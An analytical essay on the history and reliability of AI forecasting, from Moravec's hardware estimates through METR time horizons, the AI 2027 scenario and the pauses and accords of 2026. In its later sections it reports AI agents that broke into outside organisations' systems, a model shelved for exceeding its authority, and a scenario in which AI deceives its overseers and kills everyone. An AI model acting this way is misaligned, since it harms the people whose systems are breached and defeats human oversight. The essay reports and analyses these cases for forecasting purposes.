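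### How common the optimism was

Muehlhauser concluded that the early optimism was real but that later writers had exaggerated it. Most early AI papers contained no forecast of human-level machines, and people who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 percent expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent after more than 50 years. The commercial boom of the early 1980s mostly involved narrow "expert systems", such as one that configured computer orders and saved its owner about $40 million a year.

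Some people at the time also doubted the method. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised it in a 1965 RAND report that Muehlhauser thought largely correct. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested in 1961 that recognising patterns might require a different type of computer, in which components worked together in groups and none had a simple function by itself. This describes a neural network fairly well. But in 1963 he expected little from simulated nerve nets for a decade or two, and warned that forecasters "cannot foresee the great and sudden mutations in scientific evolution".

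### Forecasts from computing power

The roboticist Hans Moravec thought Simon's generation had misjudged the problem because they ignored hardware. As a student in the early 1970s, he found his laboratory's computer far too slow even for simple vision. His adviser, John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls McCarthy estimating that these would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

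Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, described the arrival of intelligent machines as "paced by the growth of computing power". He estimated the power they would need from the retina, the light-sensitive layer of the eye:

1. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points in an image, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS).
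3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes about 100 million MIPS.

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) extended past trends and concluded that cheap machines would match the brain in the 2020s.

Forecasts of when computers will match the brain depend heavily on how fast computing power is assumed to grow. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), Moravec put the gap between computers and brains at a factor of one million and thought electronics could close it in ten years. A million is about 20 doublings, so computing power would have had to double every six months. Doubling every year would have closed the gap around 1998, and doubling every two years around 2018. The estimate of the brain's computing power matters just as much. Grace (2015) cites an estimate of the power needed to simulate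 the brain's nerve cells that is about 10,000 times higher than Moravec's, which adds about 27 years if computing power doubles every two years. Grace also notes that by 2009 Moravec expected the gap to take another 20 or 30 years to close.

Ray Kurzweil reported in Scientific American's *merging of mind and machine* that computer speed per dollar had doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by the late 1990s. In his appendix *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, he estimated that the brain performs 10^16 calculations per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure, and predicted that $1,000 would buy that much computing power around 2023. According to one commentator's reading of Kurzweil's own data, in Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity*, computers fell short of that forecast by a factor of about 100. That would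 put them close to Moravec's figure for the brain, though Moravec counted instructions and Kurzweil counted calculations, which are not quite the same unit.

These are the best long-range forecasts in the early record of AI, and they were forecasts of how fast AI would progress. Moravec named the 2020s, and in 2022 millions of people began talking to a computer that could answer questions on almost any subject. But he got the date right partly by luck, because he was estimating what a cheap machine would need to *run* a mind. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations to *train*. A single machine running at the speed Moravec considered equivalent to the brain would have needed about 100 years to do that. Companies supplied the extra power by running thousands of chips at once. The economist Robin Hanson had raised a related question in an exchange, Hanson and Moravec (1998),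 asking whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the largest one in existence.

In the same exchange, Moravec argued that most human intelligence is unconscious and requires terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as fast computers, which was a good guess. But he expected engineers to achieve it by repeating the brain's evolution in robots. In his book, he predicted robots as clever as a lizard by 2010, a mouse by 2020, a monkey by 2030 and a person by 2040. Instead, language models could discuss Shakespeare while robots still struggled to clear a table.

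### Modis and the S-curve objection

Kurzweil expected a "singularity" around 2045, when machine intelligence would transform human life beyond recognition. The physicist Theodore Modis, who had collected much of the historical milestone data Kurzweil used, drew the opposite conclusion from it. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), Modis argued that natural growth always follows an S-curve.

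Modis also estimated how much growth was left. An exponential curve lies about 15 percent above the matching S-curve when the S-curve has reached 13 percent of its ceiling. Modis considered this the point where the two curves become distinguishable, and the ceiling is then about seven times higher. In his examples of oil production, transistors and world population, the supposed "knee" of the exponential came at 7 to 13 percent of the ceiling. He concluded that such trends could grow at most 14-fold from there, too little for a singularity.

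Kurzweil agreed that each technology levels off but thought that new ones would keep the overall growth exponential, much as Ayres had argued with his envelope curves. Modis replied that the envelope levels off too. Fisher and Severini (2025) observe in *Making AI Inevitable* that Kurzweil and Modis were disagreeing about which curve to fit.

Modis's estimates show how hard it is to find a ceiling. In 2005 he calculated that internet use in the United States had levelled off at 72 percent of the population. Fisher and Severini put the figure at about 92 percent today. He expected use outside America and the European Union to level off for a time at 33 percent, but by 2022 about two-thirds of the world was online. He also expected the number of transistors on a microprocessor to grow less than eightfold before it levelled off. Intel's Poulson chip, one of his latest data points, had 3.1 billion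 transistors. Nvidia's H100 of 2022 had 80 billion, about 26 times as many, although it is a different kind of chip. Modis allowed for new S-curves after a decade or so of slow growth, which makes his theory hard to refute.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes the same mistake in official forecasts of solar power, which predicted year after year that growth would level off, though it continued. Modis is right that no physical growth lasts forever, but a forecaster needs to know when it will stop. A forecaster in 2005 also could not have learned from an exponential or an S-curve that the extra computing power would go into predicting words.

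### Graphics chips, ImageNet and AlexNet

Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and passes the sum to the next layer. To train the network, a computer compares its output with the right answer, works out how much each weight contributed to the error and changes every weight slightly to reduce that error. Several researchers independently discovered this procedure, called backpropagation, between the 1960s and the 1980s. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used it to read handwritten postcodes. Larger networks needed more computing power and more training examples than most researchers had.

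The computing power for deep learning came from chips built for video games. A graphics chip draws a moving scene by doing the same arithmetic on thousands of points at once, and a neural network needs nearly the same kind of calculation. Game players had paid for two decades of improvement in these chips without thinking of AI. The match was lucky for the field, but many people noticed it. A Microsoft team trained networks on graphics chips in 2006, a year before Nvidia released software that made its chips much easier to program for other purposes. Groups at Stanford and in Lugano, Switzerland, had done the same by 2010.

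The examples depended more on one person, Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton. She wanted photographs of thousands of kinds of object, while most of her colleagues were working on better algorithms. Paying students to sort the photographs would have taken decades. Then a graduate student happened to mention Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments, and workers there labelled millions of images. Li's team published the collection, ImageNet, in 2009 and started an annual contest in 2010.

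Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the 2012 contest with a network now known as AlexNet. They trained it for five or six days on two gaming graphics cards. The right label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3 percent of the test images, compared with 26.2 percent for the best rival. Within a couple of years, neural networks dominated the contest.

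Without AlexNet, the turn to neural networks would probably have come a year or two later. The Lugano group's network had already beaten people at recognising traffic signs in 2011. Researchers from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM reported jointly in 2012 that neural networks were better than the older methods at recognising speech, and that work did not use ImageNet. The creation of ImageNet is a stronger candidate for a contingent event, because the other image collections were smaller or poorly labelled, but the speech results would have persuaded companies to invest anyway.

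### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks failed for decades because ordinary processors handle one small operation after another, and succeeded when graphics chips happened to suit them. Hooker worried that other approaches now faced the same problem through a form of lock-in. Chip makers design for today's networks, so an idea that needs a different kind of arithmetic runs slowly, gives poor results and attracts little money.

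The usual reply is that rising computing power would have favoured neural networks anyway. Richard Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that methods using more computing power repeatedly beat methods that rely on human knowledge, in chess, Go, speech and vision.

Published speed comparisons allow a rough estimate of how much the games industry mattered. The Stanford group reported in 2009 that a graphics chip trained some large networks up to 70 times faster than an ordinary processor. Intel, which sold ordinary processors, replied in 2010 that with well-written software graphics chips were on average only 2.5 times faster across a range of tasks. If the power of ordinary processors doubled every two years, they would have needed about 12 years to close the larger gap and less than three to close the smaller one. Rich companies could also have bought more machines. In 2012 Google trained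 a very large network on 16,000 ordinary processor cores, and a year later a Stanford group trained one of similar size on three machines with graphics chips.

By this estimate, games brought deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) forward by three to 12 years. The reply to Hooker is convincing when it compares neural networks with their main rivals of 2010. Many of those rivals slowed down so much as the number of examples grew that faster chips would have helped them less than they helped neural networks. The reply is weaker against ideas that nobody has tested properly because no suitable chip exists, so there is no record to judge them by.

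### From the transformer to ChatGPT

In 2017 eight researchers at Google published the transformer, a network design for translating languages. Earlier networks read a sentence one word at a time, but a transformer processes all the words together. For each word it scores how relevant every other word is, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the information from the other words. A graphics chip can do these calculations in parallel, so the design also had the luck Hooker described of suiting the hardware already available.

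The transformer's main component was a kind of scoring called attention, which a Montreal group had already added to a translation network in 2014. Facebook researchers published another translation design that processed words in parallel a month before Google published the transformer. In 2018, four groups published versions of the general approach of training a network on a large body of text and then adapting it to other tasks, and two of them used older network designs. A different network might have become the standard, but it would probably have done a similar job.

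In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, published scaling laws for language models. They measured a model's loss, which is how badly it predicts the next piece of text. When data and computing power are not the limit, the loss *L* falls with the number of weights *N* roughly as *L* ∝ *N*^(−0.076), so ten times as many weights cut the loss by about 16 percent. A team at the Chinese company Baidu had found similar regularities in 2017, so this too was a multiple discovery.

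OpenAI acted on the result sooner than others, and in May 2020 it described GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. It could easily have decided not to spend so much on one kind of model. Google's DeepMind, for example, was better known for systems that learned games by trial and error. But by early 2022 Google, DeepMind and a partnership of Microsoft and Nvidia had all announced language models larger than GPT-3.

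The scaling laws predict only the loss, and nobody had a formula for the point at which a model could write a working program or a passable essay.

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview on 30 November 2022, and within two months it had an estimated 100 million users. Google had a comparable system, LaMDA, but had kept it from the general public, and Anthropic had trained a chatbot without releasing it. Two weeks before ChatGPT's release, Meta had put out a model for scientific writing and withdrawn it after three days of criticism. OpenAI's decision determined the timing, but other companies already had similar technology, and someone else would almost certainly have released a popular chatbot within a year or so.

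The open Web, which is older than any of these steps, may have been the hardest ingredient to replace. GPT-3 learned mostly from text that anyone could copy from the Web, and ImageNet's photographs also came from there. If CERN had not given away the Web's software, far less text might have been free to collect. Researchers would still have had books and newspapers, but language models might have come later, or only from companies that owned closed online services.

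### What forecasters expected in 2010 to 2016

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) was the most influential book about advanced AI before language models. Bostrom relied on surveys of experts for dates, and concluded that machines would probably reach human-level intelligence by mid-century. Fisher and Severini point out that people who answer such surveys may already think the subject is important, and that many respondents came from conferences the pollsters had organised.

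Bostrom considered several routes to superintelligence, including software that improves itself, computer emulation of a human brain and genetic selection. His main worry was a machine that pursues a fixed goal by unwelcome means. A machine told to make people smile, for example, might paralyse their faces. He expected programmers to struggle to write human values in code. Language models removed part of this difficulty by learning from human writing what people usually mean by such requests. Bostrom had also foreseen a problem that remains, which is that a machine might understand what people meant and still not act on it.

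He also thought that a machine with an adult's command of language would probably be able to do everything else people can do, or be very close to it. In 2022 ChatGPT wrote fluent prose but made mistakes in simple arithmetic. The closest thing to ChatGPT in his book is an "oracle", a system that only answers questions.

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, summarise earlier surveys, by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, Katja Grace's team and Toby Walsh, and report their own from 2018. These are the median dates for an even chance, with answers given in years from the survey converted to calendar years:

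| Survey | What machines would do | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012 | Reach high-level machine intelligence | 2040 |
| Grace's team, 2016 | Reach high-level machine intelligence | 2061 |
| Grace's team, 2016 | Outperform people at all jobs | 2136 |
| Walsh, AI researchers | Reach high-level machine intelligence | 2065 |
| Walsh, readers of an article about poker | Reach high-level machine intelligence | 2039 |
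| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | Be able to do 90% of paid human tasks | 2043 |

Grace's team meant their two questions to be logically equivalent, but the answers differ by 75 years. A gap that large makes the dates a poor guide to the pace of progress.

Müller and Bostrom also asked about method, which few surveys did. Respondents could choose more than one kind of research that might contribute most to human-level machines. Nearly half chose cognitive science, about 40 percent neural networks and a little over a third large datasets. Nearly half of those from conferences on general AI chose brain emulation, but none of the most-cited AI researchers did. The survey began in 2012, the year of AlexNet, and the combination of neural networks, data and fast hardware was already on the list but did not stand out from the other options.

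The researchers who answered Grace's team in 2016 expected machines to translate as well as an amateur by about 2024 and to write a good high-school essay by 2026. ChatGPT could write one in 2022, so the experts were too cautious about essays, the reverse of Simon's mistake. The questionnaire listed translation, essays and simple programming separately, so respondents could date each ability but had no place to predict that a single system would learn all three from predicting text.

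## 2023 to December 2026: forecasts of transformative AI and the events they leave out

ChatGPT led AI researchers to bring their forecasts forward by more than a decade. Katja Grace's team repeated its survey in 2022 and again in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. In 2022, the researchers' median estimate was that machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In 2023, the median estimate was 2047. GPT-3 had been available for two years by the 2022 survey, so researchers could have considered much of the evidence then.

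Since then, forecasters have concentrated on transformative AI, which would affect society about as much as the industrial revolution did. They extend measured curves, question panels and write scenarios, all methods that were familiar at RAND in 1964. A few have also tried to calculate the chance that an outside event will interrupt progress.

### METR's time horizons

The most widely used curve comes from METR, a non-profit organisation in California that tests AI models. METR gives each model tasks, mostly in software and research, that people have also attempted, and measures difficulty by how long people took. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve of this general form:

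*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*β*)

*P* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *H* is the horizon, and *β* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If *β* is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon will complete 80 percent of half-hour tasks, 50 percent of two-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks. The two hours are a person's working time, and the model may finish in minutes.

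In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a horizon of three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but about every three months since 2024. Later estimates of the recent doubling time are closer to four months.

Soon few of the test's tasks were too hard for the best models, and by May METR considered any result above 16 hours unreliable, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it posts its results. In November, METR published a revised set of measurements, with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

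Small differences in the doubling time change the forecast a lot. A 16-hour horizon that doubles every four months reaches 1,024 hours in two years, or about six months of full-time work. If it doubles every seven months, it reaches only about 172 hours, or one month of work.

METR's doubling time seems more reliable than its time horizon estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people timed on the tasks were unusually fast or slow. An error of that size is about 1.2 doublings, so it would move a forecast date by only about five months.

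A more serious objection is that equal proportional increases in task length may not be equal increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models moved through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, which may have made progress look faster than it was. But growth did not slow afterwards. By METR's January figures, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in nine months of 2025, a doubling every 3.7 months.

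Like the envelope curves of the 1960s, METR's chart shows a trend that continues through changes in how companies build the models. The largest recent change came in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for correct answers, to train o1 to reason at length before replying. Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek released similar models within about four months, so the method would probably have arrived without OpenAI.

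Reinforcement learning also affected what AI became good at, because it works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did poorly in November on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecaster who extends the time-horizon curve is mainly predicting progress on work with checkable answers. The curve does not show whether models will also get better at choosing research questions.

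### Scenarios, panels and official reports

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses people at everything. The story's one redirecting event is a vote that comes only after the technology has arrived on schedule. Staff find signs that their most advanced system is deceiving them, and a committee of executives and officials votes on whether to keep using it. In one ending they continue and the machines eventually kill everyone, while in the other they slow down and people survive.

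The project's later updates give dates on the condition that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. This is an honest way to set politics aside, but it makes the dates earlier than an unconditional forecast would, because a law or a war could delay the technology and nothing can make it arrive faster than is feasible. Readers who forget the condition, as readers of the 1935 population forecast did, will expect AI too soon.

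People who have tested the *AI 2027* scenario disagree about whether actual events are ahead of it or behind. The technologist Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the scenario with data on how OpenAI's staff use AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that the models completed 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's curve implied. Naam thinks the benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and that ordinary work is messier. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, looked at how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic and judged that events were several months ahead of the scenario. Both could be right, because a tool can speed up research a good deal without completing long projects by itself.

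Panels of experts give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026, using a demanding standard under which AI must outperform a top-tenth professional in every occupation that is mainly not physical. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If it did arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. The experts' answers implied about a 40 percent chance by 2050, half of the 80 percent, though combining two medians in this way is only approximate.

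This forecast is supposed to account for everything that might happen, including wars and new laws, but it consists of a single date. Someone who disagrees with the panel therefore cannot tell whether the experts doubt the technology or expect governments to stop it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives three plausible paths for AI progress by 2030 instead of a central date. Progress could slow or level off, continue at recent rates, or accelerate sharply if AI speeds up AI research. This is more cautious than most forecasts of the 1960s. But all three paths concern the pace of change, and none involves people building a different kind of AI.

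### Multiplying the ways progress might fail

The most explicit attempt to include outside events came from an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, considered artificial general intelligence (AGI) that could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They broke the forecast into ten steps, and estimated the chance of each on the assumption that the earlier ones had gone well:

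| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers find the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than a human worker | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity expands enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Problems caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
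| War does not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail it | 95% |

The first five figures multiply to about 1.1 percent and the last five to about 38 percent, which gives a final estimate of 0.4 percent. The estimate is low mostly because of the technical steps. Even if nothing could derail progress, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would have given AGI only about a 1 percent chance by 2043, but they gave it a 41 percent chance by 2100.

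Multiplying conditional probabilities is mathematically correct, but the probabilities are hard to estimate well. Suppose AI is either easy or hard to build, with an even chance of each. If it is easy, each of five steps has a 90 percent chance of success, and if it is hard, each has a 10 percent chance. Each step considered alone has a 50 percent chance, and multiplying those five chances gives 3 percent. The true chance of completing all five is 30 percent, because success at one step is evidence that AI is easy. A forecaster who conditions correctly has to raise the estimate for the second step to 82 percent and for the third to 89 percent. Few people raise their estimates that far, because they have to imagine having already been surprised several times.

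In estimating the risk of war, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were largely concerned about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where one company makes most of the world's advanced chips. But an earlier step in the table assumes that chip production has expanded enormously. If so, factories elsewhere might be making many of the chips, and an invasion would do less damage. After critics pointed this out, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accepted that their figure for war may have depended too much on where companies made chips in 2023.

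The table also includes events that could stop AI but none that could put it back on schedule. Such helpful surprises might include a race between governments, an investment boom and a scientific breakthrough by an expensive early AGI. If each of these three had a 5 percent chance of putting AGI back on schedule, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.95³, or 14 percent, and the estimate for 2043 would rise from 0.4 to about 14.5 percent. With a 1 percent chance for each, it would still rise to 3.3 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that including such surprises would give much higher numbers.

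These objections weaken the 0.4 percent figure more than the method. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list regulation, war and depression separately, so readers can see the assumption about each one and replace the figures they disagree with. Readers cannot do this with the forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. However, the five derailments are all delays. A war might also lead governments to build military AI instead of commercial AI, and a regulation might favour small specialised systems over general ones. The calculation leaves out events that change what people build without changing the speed of progress.

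### Did the events of 2026 change anything?

In the summer of 2026, companies were testing AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) when the agents broke into several outside organisations' computer systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on all leading AI companies to slow down. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

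Several companies paused some of their work. OpenAI suspended part of the training of its newest models for two weeks in August. In late September, after another incident, it announced a wider pause on training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Anthropic stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. These pauses are the kind of delay Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had in mind when they estimated a 10 percent chance that AI would derail its own progress.

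By the autumn the pauses had not visibly slowed Anthropic, which had completed training runs in July, in August to September and in September to October. METR spent 11 weeks investigating the company and reported on 5 November that Anthropic's models' benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI's help with research.

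Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect. Those using the company's most capable internal model thought on average that it made them 12 times as productive. This estimate comes from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without help. Even if the estimate is accurate, it could be consistent with METR's figure. If AI made 52 percent of the work 12 times as fast and left the other 48 percent unchanged, all the work together would take 0.48 + 0.52/12, or about 0.52, of the original time, making it about 1.9 times as fast overall. The unchanged work would then limit any further acceleration.

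METR found no sign of significant bottlenecks, but outsiders cannot check this because, as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis. METR's figure of 1.9 is also an average over a year, most of it before the pauses, so a slowdown that began in September would barely show. OpenAI paused more of its work, so its results would be a better test. The slow growth that Naam found at OpenAI between June and October might partly reflect the August pause, although he attributes the gap to the difference between real work and benchmarks.

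OpenAI's decision not to release a model could matter more than the pauses. In September, Reuters and other news organisations reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority in internal tests. Anthropic had also finished three models between July and October without releasing them. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's acceleration is visible only when these internal models are included. Based on public models alone, one can argue that the rate of progress has hardly changed, apart from one jump.

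If companies routinely keep their best systems for their own research, AI will have become a different kind of technology, as well as changing pace. ChatGPT made the newest technology available to almost anyone within months. AI that mostly helps a few companies improve it further would have different users and effects, even with the same abilities. But companies have always held models back for a time to test them, and OpenAI may release this model or a successor once it behaves as intended. If the gap between internal and released models kept widening for a year or two, that would be much stronger evidence of a new direction.

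On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to adopt internal controls, hire outside auditors and set up board committees. Unlike AT&T's 1956 settlement, the accord has no legal force, so it is the weakest of these candidates for an event that changes AI's direction. It could become more important if Congress made the promises law, or if customers refused to buy from a company whose auditors had objected.

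None of these events had clearly redirected AI by December 2026, but it is too soon to expect clear evidence. Someone judging the wartime radar contracts in 1947, before the lasting rise in patents, would have concluded that the contracts had no permanent effect.

### Rapid transformation or normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, made the best-known case against expecting a sudden transformation in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing useful products, and adopting those products, and argue that each stage has its own speed limit.

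Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the electric motor. Factory owners gained little at first when they replaced a central steam engine with an electric one. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned factories around many small motors and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly in work where mistakes are dangerous, such as medicine. They also cite a survey in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, though it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

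METR's findings about Anthropic do not refute this argument, because they concern invention, the stage that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to move fastest. Anthropic's staff also know the tools better than almost anyone, and the company needs no regulator's permission to change how it writes software. Naam's data from OpenAI support the view that even at an AI company, real work lags behind benchmarks. Kapoor was not surprised that models did badly on METR's open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America.

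People who expect a rapid transformation reply that electricity could not redesign factories, while AI may be able to do much of the work of adapting itself to an office or laboratory. This difference from earlier technologies is real, but it depends on AI acquiring the judgement that METR found lacking. Later tests on open-ended work should therefore help settle the disagreement.

Fisher and Severini think the dispute rests less on technical knowledge than on beliefs about history. They divide those who expect AI to transform society into a strong camp, which considers the transformation inevitable, and a weak camp, which considers it likely. Among sceptics, weak ones such as Modis fit a different curve to the same history, while strong ones such as the philosopher Margaret Boden doubt that anyone can usefully predict technology over the long term.

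Fisher and Severini argue that people who expect transformation have more to prove than those who don't, because they have to show that intelligence can exist outside biology and that we could recognise it, that history will continue to work as it has, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. War or an economic crisis could break the trend. So could bottlenecks, if each new problem takes more effort to solve than the last. Fisher and Severini cite economists who found that research productivity has been halving about every 13 years.

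This burden is heaviest for a forecast like Kurzweil's, which depends on a curve continuing for decades. A forecast of what AI will do in 2028 needs the curve to continue for only two years, and predicting which tasks a model will complete does not require a theory of intelligence. Fisher and Severini acknowledge that the weaker forms of the argument are easier to defend.

They also warn that belief in a forecast can help make it come true. A government that thinks AGI is inevitable has a reason to build it before its rivals do. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) describes an earlier case. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that uranium might be used to build a new and extremely powerful kind of bomb. The warning helped start the American project that built the atomic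 bomb, although Germany never made a sustained effort to build one.

### Should past surprises make people discount today's forecasts?

Someone who has read about hibernation and rocket liners may reason as follows:

1. Most long-range technology forecasts have failed.
2. They failed because unforeseen events changed technology's direction.
3. Such events are just as likely to affect AI.
4. Today's forecasters have not allowed for them.
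5. Transformative AI is therefore less likely by any given date than they claim.

The old forecasts had a poor record, especially on dates, although those about computers and communication were often right. It is much harder to show that unforeseen events caused the failures. Hibernation proved too difficult, and reactors and supersonic airliners proved too expensive. A reader could fairly discount AI forecasts because experts misjudge difficulty and cost, but that is a different argument from saying that forecasts leave out important events.

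Not all forecasters ignore such events. The AI Futures Project makes its forecast conditional on some of them not happening, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave probabilities for five of them, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts could account for all of them. Discounting a forecast for an event it already includes would count the same risk twice. The argument applies best to people who extend METR's curve and present the result as what will happen.

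For those forecasts, the size of the discount depends on how far ahead they look. The formula exp(−*hT*) gives the chance that no redirecting event occurs in *T* years if such events occur at an average rate of *h* a year. Here it is for a forecast that looks two years ahead, to December 2028, and one that looks 24 years ahead, to the panel's date of 2050:

| Average gap between events | Chance of none in 2 years | Chance of none in 24 years |
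|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 67% | under 1% |
| 15 years | 88% | 20% |
| 33 years | 94% | 48% |
| 100 years | 98% | 79% |

If such an event happens once every 15 years, the two-year forecast has a good chance of avoiding one, but the 24-year forecast does not. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders chose figures that imply a similar rate. A 62 percent chance of derailment over 20 years corresponds to about one derailment every 20 years, or a 9 percent chance in any two-year period. They advised people forecasting only five or ten years ahead to assume lower odds of derailment.

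Calendar time may be the wrong measure, however. Scientific surprises might become more frequent as research speeds up, though wars and elections do not. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast, the next two years will contain as much research as 3.8 years did before. If all surprises came from research, the chance of none in those two years would be exp(−3.8/15), or 78 percent, instead of 88 percent.

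The table gives only the chance of an interruption, so a discount also requires an estimate of what an interruption would do. Let *p*₀ be the chance of transformative AI by some date if no redirecting event occurs, and *p*₁ the chance if one does. The overall chance is:

*P* = exp(−*hT*) × *p*₀ + (1 − exp(−*hT*)) × *p*₁

Suppose *p*₀ is 60 percent, an event cuts the chance to 30 percent, and events come every 15 years on average. The overall chance is then 56 percent for the two-year forecast and 36 percent for the 24-year one. But if half the events raise the chance to 90 percent and half lower it to 30 percent, *p*₁ is also 60 percent, so the forecaster should be less certain but has no reason to lower the forecast.

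History gives little reason to assume that surprises mostly cause delay. Einstein's letter, Sputnik and the wartime contracts sped up the technologies they affected. The embargo sped up nuclear power in France and helped to slow it in the United States. These examples are a biased sample, because people remember the events that produced something and seldom hear about the inventions that a war or a bankruptcy prevented. Even so, anyone who wants to apply a discount for surprises should explain why the next one would slow AI down. A serious accident would be one reason, since it might turn voters against AI, and the Austrian vote of 1978 showed that voters can reject a technology.

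Karnofsky goes further in his 2021 essay on the burden of proof, arguing that people should be open to disruptive and even revolutionary change over several decades before they consider any details of AI research. If the future is that hard to predict, people should also be less confident in a forecast that 2050 will look much like today. His point is fair, but it supports being open to radical change in general, which includes many possibilities other than AI.

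Forecasters can also argue that several routes lead to the same capability. If three companies or research methods each have an even chance of success and do not depend on one another, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent. An accident at one company would then affect who builds the technology more than whether anyone does. But the leading companies mostly train similar networks on similar chips, and Taiwan makes most of those chips. If all three routes need Taiwan's factories, and those factories have a 30 percent chance of closing, the chance that at least one route succeeds falls to 0.7 × 0.875, or about 61 percent.

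Having several possible routes to a capability also protects only broad forecasts. "AI will do most office work" could come true through language models or a method nobody has tried yet. "People will rent this work from a few American companies" requires a particular method, particular firms, and governments that permit the arrangement. Many more events could prove it wrong, as they could have for a forecast of light-water reactors. Past surprises are therefore a better reason to distrust detailed descriptions of an AI-run economy than to distrust a forecast that a broad capability will arrive in two years.
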